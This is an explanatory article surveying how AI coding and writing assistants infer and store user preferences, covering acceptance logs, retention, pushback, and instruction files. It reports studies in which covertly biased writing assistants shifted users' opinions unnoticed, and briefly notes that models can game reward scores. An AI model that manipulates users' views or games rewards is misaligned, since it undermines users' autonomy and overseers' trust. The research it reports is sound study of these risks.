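# How AI coding and writing assistants learn and adapt to user preferences

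## What these assistants adapt to, and when

AI coding and writing assistants are built on large language models, which generate text in response to input text. Programmers use them to complete lines, fix bugs and add tests, and writers use them to draft e-mails, summarise documents and revise prose. Much of their output is correct, in that the program runs or the summary matches its source, but still not what the user wanted. For example, one programmer may delete code comments that another would have asked for. An assistant adapts to preferences when it changes its output, or how it produces that output, to suit a particular person or team.

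### Assistants and agents

The simplest coding assistants offer inline completion. As the programmer types, the tool displays a possible continuation, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke. Chat assistants take a request in words and return code. An agent takes many steps by itself. It reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results until it determines that the task is complete, and it may change a whole repository (a project's folder of code and history). Writing tools cover a similar range, from suggesting the next phrase to composing a full e-mail from rough notes.

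Much of what an assistant can learn about a user's preferences depends on how often the user sees its work. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, compared 22 systems and found that vendors use "copilot" for tools that carry out one step at a time and let the user see each step and keep or correct it. Coding agents plan many steps and show the user the final result. One product can offer both. GitHub Copilot, a widely used programming assistant, began as a copilot and later gained an agent mode. A copilot can get a reaction to every step, but an agent may make dozens of choices before the user objects, and the objection may not identify which choice was wrong.

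### What counts as a preference

A preference is what a person wants among outputs or ways of working that would all count as correct. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to code in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, where a choice is subjective only if both options give a working program. They study four such choices: how heavily to comment the code, how far to divide it into separate functions, how complex an algorithm to use, and how readable to make it. They measure commenting, for instance, as the share of lines that are comments. The choice of algorithm fits this definition somewhat less well, because they compare programs whose running time grows at different rates, and on a large enough input the slower one may be too slow for anyone to accept.

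Preferences about ways of working are more about how the user and assistant collaborate than about what they produce. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), a benchmark of repeated sessions between a user and an assistant, includes a preference for direct answers without preamble. A developer may also want to see a plan before an agent edits any files, even if the resulting code would be identical.

Three other things are easy to confuse with a preference.

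| | Coding example | Writing example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The function returns the right total for every valid invoice | The summary gives the same figures as its source |
| Requirement | The change must leave the database's structure alone, because the analyst has no permission to alter it | The abstract must stay under 250 words, because the journal rejects longer ones |
| Fact about the project | The repository keeps its tests in a folder called "tests" | The report's readers are the company's board |
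| Preference | The developer wants a bug fixed by a small change, not by restructuring the file | The writer wants notes as bullet points, not paragraphs |

The example of the analyst comes from *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which points out that correct code can still be unsuitable for its user. Work that breaks a requirement is unusable, whatever the user's taste. A project fact is true or false regardless of what anyone wants, so software can check it. GitHub, for example, stores facts about a repository with pointers to the supporting code, and its assistant checks that code again before relying on a fact. Whether a developer likes small changes can't be looked up in any file, so the evidence has to come from the developer.

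The same words can belong in different rows. "Use pytest", a popular framework for testing Python programs, is a fact if the repository already does so, a requirement if the team's automatic checks run nothing else, and a preference if the developer could equally well have chosen another framework. Stating a preference can also turn it into a requirement. In an example from *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a Fibonacci function that uses a loop. A recursive version, one that calls itself, passes the same tests but doesn't follow the instruction. Wang and colleagues build their benchmark by turning the traits of invented users into explicit demands with fixed acceptance criteria. This makes preferences measurable, though they caution that meeting stated demands is a stand-in for human satisfaction. The best agent met the demands and completed the original task in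 48 of 100 cases, on tasks selected because they were harder with the demands than without.

The word "preference" is also ambiguous. In machine learning, it often means a recorded judgement that output A is better than output B, but *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean a description in ordinary language, such as "bullet points". Unlike a recorded comparison, a description gives a reason that can carry over to the next piece of work.

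### A developer and a writer

Two invented users make the methods easier to compare. One is a developer who works in Python on several repositories and wants small, local changes, such as a fix in the function that contains the bug, with no renaming or tidying elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues count minimal, targeted edits among the expectations that ordinary correctness tests leave out. The developer also wants tests written for pytest, not unittest, Python's built-in framework.

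The writer wants bullet points in notes and an informal tone with friends. Both preferences are adapted from experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which a simulated user (a language model told to act as the user) had a different preference for each kind of document. The writer is the harder case because each preference applies only in its own setting. Bullet points would look odd in a letter to a friend, and an informal tone would be a mistake in a report to a manager. An assistant that saved only "prefers bullet points" would be right about the notes but would also use bullet points where the writer doesn't want them.

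### Signal, representation, use, revision

The notation here is mostly that of Gao and colleagues. Let *u* be the user and *x* the context, which is the request plus any other information the assistant has, such as open files or the recipient of an e-mail. The assistant produces an output *y*, which the user edits into *y′*. If the user changes nothing, *y′* = *y*. The preference description available to the assistant is *f*. The preference that actually drives the user's edits is *f\**, which the assistant never observes directly.

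Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, describe personalisation as a closed loop, which the writer's case illustrates in four steps:

1. Signal. The writer asks for notes on an article (*x*), receives three paragraphs (*y*) and rewrites them as five bullet points (*y′*).
2. Representation. From the difference between *y* and *y′*, the assistant infers *f*: "wants short bullet points when taking notes".
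3. Use. At the next request for notes, the assistant generates its output from *x* and *f* together, where before it had only *x*.
4. Revision. The writer turns one set of bullets back into prose. The assistant now has to narrow *f*, drop it, or treat the edit as an exception.

Gao and colleagues score each round by the edit distance between *y* and *y′*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They aim to keep the total over all rounds low, and they assume that an assistant's text would need the least editing possible when *f* = *f\**. A representation can be a sentence, a list of numbers or a set of trained weights, but a sentence is something a user can read and correct when it is wrong.

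How real *f\** is remains open to question. Gao and colleagues note that preferences shift over time and that people are not fully aware of their own. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that people construct preferences through interaction, so an assistant helps produce the signals it learns from. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, describe a developer who accepts suggestions freely, runs into several wrong ones, starts to want explanations and to check everything, and relaxes again once the tool proves reliable. The developer's behavior changes with their experience of the tool, even though their taste in code stays the same. A fixed *f\** is probably a fair approximation of someone's preference about bullet points but a poor one of how much explanation they want.

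### Before, during and after an interaction

*Modeling and Optimizing User Preferences in AI Copilots* (Afzoon, Jahanandish et al., 2025) sorts methods by when they detect a preference. Before an interaction, an assistant can use only existing information, such as a profile or a record of earlier behaviour. During the interaction, it can adjust immediately to what the user says and does. Afterwards, it can use the outcome to improve later work. According to the paper, profiles are rigid and insensitive to context, real-time adjustment takes a lot of computation, and feedback gathered afterwards can be biased and raises privacy concerns. Many of the methods it covers come from chatbots and recommender systems, so the division into phases applies to coding and writing assistants more reliably than the individual findings do.

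A coding assistant can learn a developer's preferences before, during, or after the work. Before it starts, the developer can write a file of standing instructions that includes using pytest. Halfway through, the developer can tell the agent to stop renaming variables. Once the change is finished, the parts the developer undid can be studied for further preferences.

Memory fits the three phases badly. If an assistant notes at the end of Monday's session that the developer reversed a large restructuring, and reads the note before starting work on Tuesday, the note comes after one interaction and before another. In VS Code, a code editor, a user can also tell the agent mid-conversation to remember a preference. The editor loads the first 200 lines of the user's saved memory at the start of every later session, so a signal that arrives during one session takes effect before the next. Xu and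 colleagues allow for this by distinguishing historical data, which exists before a task, from interaction data, which arises during it, with each feeding the other. They organise their survey by what an agent does (modelling the user, remembering, planning, acting), which avoids the problem but makes it harder to see what an assistant can know at a given moment. The three phases remain usable if one classifies a method by when it captures its signal and treats the later use as a separate question.

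The phases also depend on what counts as one interaction. When a user rejects an inline completion, the rejection comes after the interaction if each two-second exchange counts as one, but during it if the whole afternoon's session does.

### Individual, project and population level

Assistants can adapt to one person (the individual level), to everyone who works on a shared codebase or in a team (the project level), or to all users at once (the population level). *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes between single users, groups with a common persona, and everybody. Its middle level is not quite the same as a project, because two developers with opposite tastes still have to follow the conventions of the repository they share.

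Deployed tools separate personal preferences from facts about a repository. In Copilot Memory, a feature that saves information between sessions, personal preferences follow the user across repositories without affecting other contributors (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026). Before saving an entry, the assistant states whether it will be a personal preference or a repository fact that all contributors can see (GitHub, 2026).

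Deciding where an entry belongs is harder than keeping the two stores apart. The 25 software engineers whom Mokhova and colleagues surveyed confirmed that company and project requirements influence all four of their coding choices. A developer who deletes comments in one repository may dislike comments or may be following house style, and the deletion looks the same in both cases. Instructions at different levels can also conflict. GitHub gives personal instructions priority over repository and organisation instructions. This rule is clear, but following it literally would put the developer's pytest tests into a project whose other contributors all use unittest.

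At the population level, the problem is that averaging can hide individual preferences. In an example from Mokhova and colleagues, three experts compared a sparsely and a heavily commented version of the same program on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer sparse) to 5 (strongly prefer heavy). They answered 5, 1 and 1. The mean is about 2.3, a mild preference for fewer comments that none of the three expressed.

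### The basic techniques

Prompting steers a model through the text it receives, without changing the model itself. Weber describes a prompt as a combination of general instructions, information about the current situation and the task itself. To adapt to a developer, an assistant can add an instruction such as "make small, local changes and write tests with pytest" to that text. The instruction takes effect immediately, is easy to undo and works only while it stays in the input.

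When there is too much material to include in the prompt, retrieval selects some of it. Usually, the system splits stored documents into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of similar texts. It converts the new request the same way and inserts the nearest passages into the prompt. The language model that writes the answer does not choose the passages. If the writer asks for an e-mail to a friend about a problem at work, the nearest saved preference may be the one for e-mails to colleagues.

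Fine-tuning continues a model's training on more examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An adapter reduces the computation needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small additional set. In LoRA, a common type of adapter, a large weight matrix *W* stays fixed and training adjusts only two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it, giving *W* + *BA*. Each user could then have their own adapter. Gao and colleagues object that this is still expensive with very many users, and that any training after a model's release may weaken the assurance given by the developer's earlier safety tests.

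A reward model predicts how much people will like an output. Raters compare pairs of outputs, and training adjusts a scoring function *r*(*x*, *y*) until the preferred output in each pair tends to score higher. The predicted probability that people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂ is commonly σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. This formula doesn't include the user *u*, so the model learns a single scale for everybody unless someone adds *u* or *f* to the inputs. Chen and colleagues criticise the standard approach for treating preferences as static and ignoring the history of the interaction.

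Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring kinds more likely. When the scores come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, partly because a model can find outputs that score well without being any better. Afzoon and colleagues also describe direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of outputs that people have compared, raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. For code, the score often comes from automatic tests instead of people. A three-line fix and a rewrite of the whole file earn the same reward if both pass.

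## What users' actions reveal about their preferences

When two programs both pass the tests, only the user can show which one they wanted. Signals that take deliberate effort, such as rating an answer, tend to be scarce. An assistant can collect large numbers of signals from ordinary work, such as when a user deletes a line or keeps typing instead of accepting a suggestion, but each of these has several possible explanations.

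### Ratings and pairwise votes

A rating is a score or a thumbs-up for one output. The user has to stop and judge, and the rating doesn't include a reason. People also use scales differently. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, two annotators rated the success of 90 sessions from 0 to 100. They put the sessions in a similar order (rank correlation 0.76) but agreed much less on the scores themselves (intraclass correlation 0.50, where 1 would mean identical scores). If two users' scales differ like this, a 70 may mean delight from one and mild disappointment from the other.

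Pairwise votes avoid the problem of scale. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected them inside VS Code, where developers were already working. Its extension shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The developer presses Tab to accept the upper one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, or keeps typing to reject both. Accepting a completion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it, so the developer only has to read a second suggestion and wait for the slower of the two models.

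Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, or about seven each. They typically voted seven seconds after the completions appeared. The extension also served more than 4.5 million suggestions, but developers did not necessarily see all of them, so the number of votes divided by the number of suggestions is not an acceptance rate.

The extension put the two completions in random order, yet users chose the upper one 86% of the time. If the votes that depended on content split evenly between the two positions, about 72% of all votes went to the upper completion regardless of its content. Chi and colleagues checked whether users were pressing Tab by reflex. The median time was six seconds to choose the upper completion, too long for a reflex, and nine seconds to choose the lower one. Perhaps users take the upper completion if it is good enough and otherwise consider the lower one. In that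 case, a vote for the lower completion is stronger evidence of preference, because the user passed over an easier option.

Over thousands of votes, random order stops this bias from favouring any one model, but seven votes from a single developer are too few for this to work well. Chi and colleagues used the votes to rank models across all users. Like a reward model's formula, theirs has no term for the user, but it gives a score to each model instead of each output.

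Their ranking of ten models had a correlation of 0.62 with an existing ranking based on people's votes on coding questions in a chat interface, but 0.1 or less with most of the fixed benchmarks. Ten models is a small sample, but developers seem to choose based on something the benchmarks don't measure, and this varies with the type of work. Switching from web development to algorithm problems substantially changed 28 of 90 possible comparisons between models, while switching from Python to other programming languages changed only six.

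### Acceptance and rejection

Most completion tools display one suggestion and record whether the user accepts it, which produces a signal every few seconds with almost no extra effort from the user. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) logged such signals from 65 people who each wrote four short texts in English. Whenever a participant paused for a tenth of a second, the software requested a suggestion of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants could press Tab to accept it, press Escape to reject it, or keep typing, which also dismissed it.

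Participants saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 1,476 (12.3%). They deliberately rejected only 0.6% of the others, around 60 out of more than 10,000, by pressing the Escape key. In 68.8% of rejections, the participant had typed past the suggestion within half a second of its appearance, perhaps without properly considering it.

The acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on how it is calculated. Leaving out the suggestions that participants typed past within half a second would raise it from 12% to about 31%. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the rate for each text and then averaged, which gave 25% for Indian participants and 19% for Americans. Both averages are higher than the overall 12.3%, probably because people who mostly ignore suggestions see a great many of them, which lowers the overall figure. If one company reports 25% and a competitor reports 12%, the difference might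 come only from how they calculated the rate.

Acceptance also rose as the texts progressed, from 9.2% in the first third to 15.9% in the last. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model had more context by then and made better suggestions. The log can't separate this effect from fatigue, which may also have led participants to accept more, since they were paid a fixed sum and had to write at least 50 words.

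### Retention

Acceptance shows the user's first reaction to a suggestion. Retention, the share of the assistant's code or text that remains later, also reflects any change of mind. Measuring retention requires no effort from the user, but the software has to wait and be able to trace which lines or words came from the assistant.

*SWE-chat* does this for coding agents, using sessions from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs their conversations with an agent and links them to the resulting commits (saved versions of the code). Its collection software searches public GitHub repositories for these logs. By September 2026, it had gathered almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and more than 700 repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

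Baumann and colleagues measure retention by replaying every change the agent made to a file, labeling each line as the agent's or as already present, and checking which of the agent's lines reached the commit. They then calculate "coding efficiency," the percentage of all the lines the agent wrote that the user committed, and "code survival rate," which excludes lines the agent replaced itself. If an agent writes 100 lines, replaces ten of them, and the user commits 60 of the remaining 90, its coding efficiency is 60% and its code survival rate is 67%.

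Coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4% in the sessions where code could be matched to commits unambiguously, a little under half of the total. Both figures depend on more than users' taste. The survival rate leaves out code that the agent itself replaced, usually because the user had objected and asked for something else, so it misses many of the lines that users disliked most. In the first release of the data, in April 2026, coding efficiency was only 44.3%. Agents may have improved since then, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85%.

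Users may also keep code that they haven't examined. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote practically all the committed code, a practice known as vibe coding. Users kept a larger share of the agent's code in these sessions than in those where human and agent both contributed (65.0% against 55.9%), which Baumann and colleagues say could mean better output or less scrutiny. Their security results give reason to doubt that keeping code means approving of it. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.12 in commits written by humans alone. Few developers would knowingly choose the less secure code, so they probably hadn't checked some of what they kept.

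### Edits

An edit is more informative than a deletion because it includes what the user wanted instead, and algorithms that learn from edits rely on this. However, editing requires the user to do the work that the assistant was supposed to save.

Writers often edit suggestions after accepting them. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian participants changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, and Americans did so in 59.4%. The Indian participants also accepted a larger share of suggestions, but they had to correct more and gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted. Their higher acceptance rate therefore didn't show that the assistant suited them better.

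Users of coding agents seem to rewrite little of the code by hand. Baumann and colleagues found that users deleted about 30% of agent-written lines and overwrote under 3%, while the agents themselves replaced another 8%. A developer who dislikes a restructured function can discard it or tell the agent to try again, in which case the correction is in the message rather than in the code.

### Follow-up messages and interruptions

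Users can state a preference outright in a follow-up message, such as "I only wanted the bug fixed, leave the rest alone." This takes some effort, but people using an agent have to write messages anyway. Baumann and colleagues sorted these messages into ordinary continuations and three forms of pushback. In a correction, the user redirects the agent or supplies something it missed. In a rejection, the user refuses or reverses the work without offering an alternative. In a failure report, the user tells the agent that something is broken.

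In the Claude Code sessions, 45.7% of user turns were pushback of this sort. In another 4.5%, the user interrupted the agent while it was still working. Baumann and colleagues classified only the messages that were not interruptions, so the two figures don't overlap and add up to 50.2%. The 50% pushback figure in the paper's abstract includes both.

An objection rate of nearly half is striking, but it doesn't measure how often users' preferences went unmet. Failure reports are about correctness, not preferences, and corrections include cases where the user changed the requirements, which the agent could not have anticipated. The definition of an objection also excludes some clear preferences. For example, the instructions for classifying messages count "change the button color to blue" as an ordinary next step.

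The labels are also uncertain. A small language model assigned them, and when tested on 100 messages that people had labelled, it correctly distinguished pushback from everything else 79% of the time and chose the right one of the four categories 67% of the time. The two human annotators had agreed with each other on 94% of messages for the first task and 89% for the second. The 45.7% figure therefore suggests that pushback is very common, but it isn't a precise measurement.

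Interruptions are much rarer, possibly because users have to be watching the agent to interrupt it. They are disproportionately common when the agent moves from planning to editing. That step makes up 0.1% of all agent actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Many users evidently read the plan and stop the agent before it changes any code. Their objection can then only be to the plan, which makes it easier to interpret.

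A correction's meaning also depends on who makes it. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to assign the user in each session to one of four types. "Expert nitpickers" keep the same goal and make precise corrections to how the agent carries it out. "Vague requesters" give broad instructions and leave the decisions to the agent. "Mind changers" change the goal partway through, and "other" covers the rest. Expert nitpicker was the most common type, even in vibe-coding sessions, where it made up 36.7%.

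The developer who keeps asking for smaller changes would be an expert nitpicker, and an assistant could reasonably save those corrections for future requests. Corrections from a mind changer may be out of date within the hour. The assistant learns little when a vague requester raises no objection, because that user may have no view on the details.

The types describe sessions better than people. On average, 74.5% of a user's sessions matched their most common type. This match is partly automatic, because the most common type is by definition the one that fits the most sessions, and users with a single session always match. The classification is also approximate, since the model's labels matched the human labels in 69% of cases.

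All of these users chose to have their sessions logged and published, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters. The data include no private company code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. People who publish their sessions may also phrase their objections more carefully than they would in private. The rates are good evidence of how these developers work, but a company's employees could easily behave differently.

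### Silence

The most common signal is a lack of explicit feedback, and it is also the least informative. For example, a writer types past a suggestion, a developer commits an agent's work without comment, or a user abandons a session. An assistant would often be wrong to assume that the writer disliked the suggestion or that the developer approved of the work.

If a user abandons a session and throws away everything the agent did, there is no commit, and *SWE-chat* doesn't capture the session. The users who were unhappiest with an assistant may therefore contribute nothing to the data that developers use to improve it. The recorded sessions had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100, as rated by a language model. Nobody knows what share of all sessions are abandoned, but Baumann and colleagues estimated that if these sessions scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9 if they made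 up 10% of the true total and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

### One rejected suggestion, four explanations

Suppose the Python developer is writing a test for a function that adds up invoices. The assistant shows a four-line completion in the style of unittest. Two seconds later, the developer carries on typing and the completion disappears. The assistant logs the surrounding code, the completion, the two-second delay and the fact that the developer didn't accept it, but this record is consistent with at least four explanations of why they didn't.

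| Explanation | Extra observation that would support it | What the assistant could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The code was wrong | The developer's own test expects a different total | Nothing about taste |
| The timing was bad | The developer reads the same completion at the next pause and accepts it | To wait longer before suggesting |
| The developer disliked the style | The developer's own test checks the same total, but in pytest style | To use pytest here |
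| The developer never looked at it | Eye tracking, or a record that another window was active | Nothing at all |

The most useful of these observations is what the developer types next. It takes no extra effort from the developer, and it distinguishes a wrong suggestion from one in a style the developer doesn't like. If the developer's version behaves differently, the suggestion was probably wrong. If it behaves identically but looks different, the problem was more likely style. If it is almost the same as the suggestion, the content was fine and the problem was either timing or attention. An assistant that is only meant to learn the developer's taste can ignore cases of this last kind without determining whether timing or attention was the cause.

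Chi and colleagues found that the longer developers waited for a pair of completions, the less likely they were to accept either. If a slow assistant treated every rejection as evidence of bad code, it would misinterpret the rejections caused by delay.

More than one explanation can be true, and a single rewrite that uses pytest may only reflect house style. The same rewrite in several repositories would be better evidence of a personal preference. Even then, the comparison depends on the assumption that the developer would have written the same thing without seeing the suggestion.

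### When suggestions change what people want

That assumption can fail, at least in writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, which was secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence.

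Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains part of this, since the effect was larger among people who finished quickly, but it persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences. Most people did not let the assistant write for them. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

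Their opinions shifted as well. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The shifts were small in both directions, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Few participants noticed a slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

In this experiment, Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions beforehand, so they could compare groups but not measure how each person's views changed. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026) describes them in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485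 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those without one. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. The suggestions influenced these participants even though their logs would contain only rejections.

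The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about one of four topics, such as the death penalty. The opinions of people who used the assistant again moved towards its position, while those of the unaided group did not change. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. Both experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade.

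In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied how an AI assistant's suggestions influence what people write. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session on screen, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had finished working out their own ideas, and the writers then spent their effort judging and extending what the assistant offered. Topics raised in suggestions were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after accounting for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

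Agarwal and colleagues tested an assistant that, unlike all of these, was not deliberately biased. In their full experiment, 118 participants, 60 from India and 58 from the United States, wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and composed an email asking their boss for leave. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o, which was given no cultural instructions, and the others wrote without suggestions.

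On a scale where 1 means the same content and style, the average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without the assistant and 0.54 with it. The Indians' writing shifted towards the Americans' unaided writing more than the Americans' shifted towards theirs, although both shifts were small. The effect extended beyond the choice of foods and other cultural objects. In the e-mails, which mention few such objects, a simple classifier identified the writer's country 83% of the time without the assistant but only 60% with it. Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence, since the assistant reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

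On average, 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' assisted texts came from GPT-4o. An assistant that treated those texts as examples of personal style would learn largely from its own suggestions and then offer more of the same. Rewarding the assistant in training when users accept or keep its suggestions could reinforce this feedback loop. Recording which words users typed would only partly help, because the suggestions also influence what people type themselves.

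These experiments concern opinions and prose, so they don't establish that a developer who sees heavily commented code every day will come to like comments. A change of taste would also not always be harmful, since people learn from good suggestions. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that satisfying preferences should not be the only aim when those preferences emerge from working with the assistant. To find out how much of a preference came from the assistant, the assistant's developers would need a comparison like the ones in these experiments. For example, they could withhold suggestions at random and look at what the same person writes without them.

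## Instructions users write before the work starts

Users who know what they want can write it down, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it. In Gao and colleagues' notation, the user supplies the preference description *f* directly, and the assistant reads it alongside each request *x*. Programmers usually put their preferences in an instruction file, a text file of standing rules that a coding agent reads when it starts work.

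### Where the rules are and when the model sees them

Many coding agents read AGENTS.md, an open format. Claude Code has its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md, and so does Cursor, an AI code editor. Teams usually keep these files in the repository so that everyone working on it shares them. Personal rules follow one user across projects, and organisation rules apply to everyone an administrator chooses. Anthropic's documentation, GitHub's documentation and Cursor's *Rules* rank repository, personal and organisation rules differently.

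| | Personal rules | Project rules | Organisation rules | Order of priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A CLAUDE.md file in the user's home folder | CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md | A CLAUDE.md file that administrators install on each machine | No fixed order |
| Cursor | Account settings, or files on the user's machine | Files in .cursor/rules, AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The team's online dashboard | Organisation, project, personal |
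| Copilot on GitHub's website | Chat settings | copilot-instructions.md, files for particular paths, or AGENTS.md | Organisation settings | Personal, project, organisation |

When a session starts, Claude Code reads the CLAUDE.md files in the current folder and every folder above it, joins them and sends them to the model ahead of the user's request. It reads CLAUDE.md files in subfolders only when the agent opens something there. Cursor lets the author of a rule choose when it applies: in every conversation, when the user works on matching files, when the agent decides from a short description that the rule is relevant, or when the user mentions it by name.

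Long instruction files take up space in the model's input, so Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines and Cursor fewer than 500. There is little evidence for a precise limit. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave Claude Code a rule to begin every function with a particular comment and found no detectable difference in compliance between files of 25 and 500 lines. The rule was very simple, and compliance with harder rules may fall more in a long file.

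Some written preferences never reach the model. Cursor applies its rules to the agent but not to Tab, its inline completion feature, so a developer who has written "use pytest" may still get unittest-style completions. Claude Code by default ignores AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md file, and a private CLAUDE.local.md file counts as one. A developer who creates that file to add one personal preference can stop the agent from reading the project's shared rules in AGENTS.md.

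### When instructions conflict

If a developer prefers pytest but the team's rules require unittest, Copilot ranks the developer's preference higher, while Cursor ranks the team's rule higher. Claude Code puts the project's rule after the personal one in the model's input, but Anthropic warns that the model may follow either. Copilot and Cursor still send the model all the applicable rules together, including the lower-ranked ones, and GitHub cautions that Copilot may not always follow them in the same way.

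A standing rule can also conflict with the current request. A developer whose instruction file specifies small changes might, for example, want a whole module restructured once. Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* ranks instructions that the user enters in the chat's instructions menu, or pins to the conversation, above every file. It would make sense for an ordinary request to take priority too, because it is newer and more specific. In Claude Code, however, the file and the request both arrive as user messages, so the model has to recognise the request as an exception. The developer can help by saying that it is one.

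The instruction file may also contradict the existing code, often because a team changed the code without updating the file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects with this problem. In one, the file required print statements but all the code used logging. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex then added a feature to each project.

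The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' tendency to follow the file to a safety measure. Agents receive the project's code as tool output, and developers train models to give instructions priority over such output so that malicious text in a web page can't redirect an agent.

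Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's personal file telling the agent to follow the existing code whenever it disagrees with the documentation. This raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. In every project they built, though, the file was the outdated source. If a team had just decided to move from unittest to pytest and updated its file first, the same sentence would probably keep the agent writing unittest tests.

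### Custom instructions and styles for writing

Writing assistants tend to keep standing instructions in account settings instead of files. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the options in ChatGPT. Custom instructions apply to every chat, and project instructions apply to a group of related chats and files. A user can also build a custom GPT, a reusable profile that combines instructions with reference files and tools.

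A writer who wants bullet points only in notes could ask for them in the instructions for a project used for notes, or write a conditional instruction such as "Use bullet points when I ask for notes." The first option depends on the writer opening the right project, and the second depends on the model correctly identifying the kind of document it is writing.

A saved style is a description of a tone or format that the writer selects when it suits the document. A house style guide sets rules for everyone who writes for an organisation. Software can check some of these rules, such as those on spelling and banned words, but checking tone takes judgement. GitHub warns that in a large, varied repository, instructions to answer like a friendly colleague or to follow a style guide stored elsewhere may not work as intended. The warning is about coding, but an organisation might also do better to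 copy the few rules a document needs into the instructions than to link to a long guide.

### What people put in the files

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2025) studied 401 public repositories with Cursor rules. They developed categories by reading the rules from 30 repositories, then used a language model to label every line of the rules in all 401. The model's labels agreed reasonably well with their own on the 30 they had read (kappa of about 0.65, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

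| Category | Share of repositories | Share of lines | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline: general good practice | 89% | 33% | Cache expensive operations |
| Project: what the software is and how to run it | 85% | 35% | What a particular folder contains |
| Convention: how this project writes code | 84% | 15% | Prefer functional components to class components |
| LLM directive: how the assistant should behave | 50% | 8% | Ask questions when the task is unclear |
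| Example: good and bad practice, or a template | 50% | 9% | A link to an earlier change |

Examples are more common than the table suggests, because Jiang and Nam removed blocks of code before labelling the rest.

Lines about the project are mostly facts, and many guidelines repeat what any experienced programmer knows, so much of this material is not about preferences. Preferences are more likely to appear in rules on code style (found in 65% of repositories), the assistant's behaviour (36%) or how much detail it should give (12%).

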